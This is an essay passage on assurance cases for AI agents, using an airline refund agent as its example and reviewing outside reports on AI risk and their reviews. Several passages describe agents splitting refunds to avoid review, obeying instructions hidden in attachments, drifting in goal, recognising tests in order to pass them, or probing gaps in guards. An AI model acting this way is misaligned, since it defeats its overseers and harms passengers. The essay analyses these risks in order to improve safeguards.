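Engineers call a doubt of this kind a *defeater*, and they can deal with it in several ways. The clerk could mark the sample again from a signed list of the rules in force. If six more decisions turned out to be wrong, the upper bound would rise to 0.96% and the claim would fail. The airline could avoid the doubt about loyalty points by limiting the claim to tickets bought with money. It can't rule out an unannounced change by a supplier, but it could run a few fixed searches every morning to check for one. It could also state in the assurance case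 that some doubt remains.

More testing would not remove most of these doubts. If the manager is 95% confident in each of the three sub-claims, confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%, because the 5% chances of error could add up to 15%. Another million test runs on February's requests could make the manager certain of the first sub-claim, but confidence in the whole case could still be as low as 90%.

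### Eight assumptions behind the argument

Richard and colleagues think the argument is usually the weakest part of such a case for agents. They reviewed 240 testing practices and drew from them eight assumptions that connect test results with behaviour in use, each of which the refund agent could violate.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | How the refund agent could violate it |
|---|---|---|
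| Bounded behaviour | They can sort behaviour into classes and test examples of each. | Two correct refunds look alike, but the agent has split one of them to avoid review. |
| Specifiable inputs | They know in advance what the system will receive. | The agent chooses what to read, and may follow an instruction hidden in a passenger's attachment. |
| Fixed connections | The set of tools and services stays as it was in the test. | The agent gains access to a partner airline's bookings. |
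| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated runs are independent samples of a stable process. | One early search result changes every later step. |
| Current evidence | A result holds until someone declares a change. | Notes from old cases alter new decisions. |
| Stable objective | The goal stays as it was in the test. | During a backlog, the agent begins to favour closing cases quickly. |
| Composability | Parts behave in the system as they did alone, and engineers can work out the behaviour of the whole from them. | Another agent's messages replace the testers' prepared pages. |
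| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it. | The reviewer has forty summaries waiting and approves them all. |

When one of these assumptions fails, it is still true that the agent decided 1,498 of the 1,500 requests correctly, and the airline still has good reason to want an error rate below one in 200. But the results come from a particular version of the system, tested under particular conditions, at chosen test points and with chosen measures. They support a claim about March only as far as each of these matches real use. Richard and colleagues warn that an organisation can meet every formal testing requirement without anyone checking how well they match.

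This diagnosis applies to tests that were carried out well. In practice the evidence itself is often faulty, for example when a judging model passes wrong answers or a clerk consults the wrong page. The review also relies on public descriptions of testing. Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes and experienced testers' unwritten habits may already fill some of the gaps.

### Claims that remain within reach

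Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods can't support a broad claim, such as that an agent is fit to handle refunds. They think four narrower kinds of claim are recoverable, provided the methods behind them mature:

- **A bounded role.** The agent is trusted only for a stated task in a stated operating envelope, for example refunds on the airline's own tickets.
- **Correctness along the way.** Testers can recognise an unsafe or invalid plan even when the final answer looks acceptable.
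- **Enforced limits.** A program checks each high-consequence action against written rules before the action takes effect.
- **Known variation.** Testers have measured how much results differ between runs when nothing has changed.

Enforced limits are probably the easiest of these to establish. Software checks each of the model's tool calls before it runs, so a forbidden payment never reaches the payment tool. Engineers can prove properties of the written policy before release, and comparing each proposed action with the policy then takes little computing. They can't prove in this way that the agent serves its purpose, because a goal such as "treat passengers fairly" isn't exact enough for a program to check.

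Claims that a system's intermediate steps were correct are weaker, because they often depend on a model to judge trajectories. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised the false-positive rates of these judges by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues recommend using model judges to explore and sort runs, but not to certify a system. A bounded role is harder to define in war than on the road, because an enemy will try to push the system outside its operating limits.

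### Evidence with an expiry date

In the refund case, the hardest sub-claim to keep true is that the system in use is the one tested. Organisations usually retest when someone declares a change, such as a new model version, but an agent with a memory can change without anyone declaring it. In one of Richard and colleagues' examples, a military system passes its picture of the ships at sea from one watch to the next. The picture mixes what the sensors observed with what the system inferred, and the relieving officer can't tell the two apart. Resetting the memory would restore the tested system, but the navy would lose the continuous picture it wanted the system to provide.

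The airline has the same problem on a smaller scale. Clearing the agent's notes after each case keeps the evidence from February valid, but the agent then can't remember that a passenger wrote yesterday. If the airline lets the agent keep its notes, someone has to be able to notice when the agent's behaviour changes, find the cause and correct it.

The airline could detect changes by keeping a frozen copy of the system as tested and giving it a sample of live requests. Suppose the copy and the live system disagree on 1% of requests in the first week, when both have empty memories, and on 4% in the sixth. If they use the same tools and policy library, the extra three percentage points probably come from the notes in the live system's memory. A clerk can then read the disagreements to see which system was right.

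To find the cause, engineers replay the disputed cases with recorded tool replies, removing or altering one note at a time. They can compare the results with those of a copy that has no memory. The replay covers only interactions the software recorded, so a missing record can hide the cause.

Correcting the error can be harder than finding it. The agent may have copied "passengers have 48 hours" into a summary or passed it to another agent, and deleting the original note leaves those copies in place. Engineers can trace the copies only if the system recorded the source of each note when writing it, and Richard and colleagues found that few systems do this.

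Some of the old evidence can remain valid after a deliberate change. If the airline replaces its model, it has to repeat the tests of refund decisions, but its evidence that the payment tool never pays the same instruction twice still holds. Richard and colleagues suggest deciding in advance which results will still hold after which changes, and pre-approving a limited range of changes. However, they found no established method of setting a new baseline for a system whose behaviour has shifted without a declared change.

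Monitoring takes time to detect a change. Suppose a clerk checks 50 random decisions on each of five working days, and the airline raises an alarm if there are four or more errors in a week. At an error rate of 0.4%, there would be about one false alarm a year. If the rate rose to 2%, the airline would have about a 73% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. By the end of that week, an airline that handles 10,000 refunds a month would already have made nearly 50 wrong decisions. That may be acceptable for refunds the airline can reverse, but this kind of monitoring is a poor safeguard against a mistake that must not happen even once.

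When nobody can produce the missing evidence in advance, Richard and colleagues propose stating when approval expires and who is responsible for the remaining risk. The airline's approval could end on March 31, or earlier if the refund rules change, a supplier replaces the model, or the weekly sample contains four errors. The head of refunds would then have to stop automatic payments until someone renewed the case.

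### Guarding the model from outside

All these measures are meant to establish what the agent will do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should rely on what the agent does as little as possible. They consider testing insufficient for a critical system, because engineers must also understand how the system works, how it could fail and what gives it its critical properties. Engineers can understand conventional software in this way, but not a language model. Further training reduces a model's harmful output only imperfectly, because the model has a huge number of defects, each of them rare.

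They would therefore treat the model as an untrusted part and have something outside it check its output while the system runs. They call this "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI", which means trying to make the model itself trustworthy. They think aligning an opaque model (making it reliably pursue the intended goals) is intractable, while guarding it is a difficult but manageable engineering task.

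At the airline, a short program in front of the payment tool could add up all the payments on a booking and block any that would bring the total above the ticket price. The claim that the airline never refunds more than a passenger paid would then depend on this program and the record of payments, not on the model. The claim would still hold if the model gained a memory, drifted from its goal or was replaced by a new version, as long as nobody opened another route to the payment tool. The assurance case would therefore no longer need an argument about how the model behaves in untested conditions.

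Few guards can be this simple. Bloomfield and Rushby place AI systems on a scale from those where AI only perceives the surroundings to those where it does everything. Even near the simple end, a guard may need AI itself. For example, a program that checks whether a driverless car has overlooked a pedestrian must also recognise pedestrians. For such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby ask for guards that are different from the main system and demonstrably more reliable. The experiments on shared errors suggest that this is hard, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a developer did have a more reliable model for the same job, they could use it in place of the original.

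The approach works better where checking is easier than doing. A conventional program can verify in seconds that a roster for 300 flight crews breaks no rest rule, even if an AI model took hours to find a good one. Letters, research and most other work by general-purpose agents have no such check. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that correctness is hard to specify for such work, and that some harm comes from a system's abilities rather than from any failure, as when it correctly answers a question about making a weapon.

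A guard also protects only what passes through it. Anthropic uses *classifiers*, programs that sort text into categories, to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Tests of the classifiers' accuracy could not have revealed that they were switched off for those chats.

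Finally, a capable model with aims of its own might look for gaps in the guard, so the guard's record against accidental errors would be a poor guide to how well it would stop such a model. Bloomfield and Rushby gave little weight to such threats in October 2025 because they thought current technology was a long way from real intelligence. That assumption is harder to rely on a year later. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research and development. A developer of such models should still use outside guards wherever a simple rule can stop a serious harm, but it also needs evidence about the model itself.

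### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic now publishes long arguments about the risk of catastrophe from its models. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that *misaligned* models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a very low but not fully negligible risk. In August 2026 the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low".

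Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating with eight claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Two claims cover undiscovered misalignment, one about the kind that affects everything a model does and one about the kind that affects only some situations. Two more concern the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The other two are that the company has considered enough ways harm could occur and that there is little risk that someone deliberately built in misalignment.

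Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It gives four grounds: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment. Each ground alone supports at most "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger claim depends on the argument that combines them.

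Several moderately strong pieces of evidence can reasonably support a strong conclusion, unless a single cause could undermine several of them at once. For example, a badly misaligned model that recognised when it was being tested could pass many assessments for that same reason. Anthropic lists as one limitation of its argument that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public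 version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR agreed in October because the model's capabilities were limited. That reason weakens as models improve, so METR's agreement gives little support to a similar claim about a much stronger successor. For that claim, Anthropic would need stronger evidence about alignment and safeguards than the reviewers were given, which they found inadequate.

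An earlier review had a similar result. Anthropic's February report argued, partly from a staff survey, that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Such evidence can show that a release went well, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

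Outside review also depends on what reviewers may see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. For its November work, METR received extensive private data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check how well the redacted evidence supports them.

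Even preparing for a reviewer can expose a gap in a company's own checks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real outside systems, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

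### When a case persuades its own authors

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had missed the key dangers. Those involved had widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

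Nancy Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that the format encourages this mistake. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and interpret doubtful evidence as support, which psychologists call *confirmation bias*. Leveson proposed that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, by looking for ways it could cause harm, and then remove or control them. At the airline, a team told to justify the March release might point to the 1,498 correct decisions, while a team told to find ways of making the agent overpay would be more likely to ask about expired pages.

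Supporters of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one and doesn't prove that all of them are bad. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the practice, but with shorter documents called "risk cases". Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, requires authors to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with them. This helps, but authors may list only the doubts they can answer. For example, the table for the refund agent looks thorough but omits passengers who share a wording that brings up the wrong rule.

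An outside reviewer is a stronger remedy. METR repeatedly rejected parts of arguments whose conclusions it accepted, which people who only want confirmation rarely do. A reviewer can still adopt the author's view of what might go wrong, so it would be better for the reviewer to search for hazards before seeing the case.

There is little evidence on whether assurance cases lead to better decisions. Accident rates can't easily settle the question, because industries that introduced safety cases often changed their rules, equipment and inspections as well. Anthropic's higher rating in August shows that a company can publish a less reassuring conclusion than before, and METR expected its review in May to lead to changes in the February report, but both examples concern documents rather than decisions. METR's four reviews in 2026, including its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026)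 in March, all agreed that the risk was low or very low, so none tested whether a company would hold back a model after an unfavourable review.

Researchers could measure part of the effect by planting faults. They could take two versions of the refund system, one with the expired 48-hour page still in its library, and have a team that doesn't know about the fault write an assurance case for each. Some managers would receive only the test results and others the full case. If managers with the full case rejected the faulty system more often, without also rejecting the sound one more often, the case would have improved their decisions.
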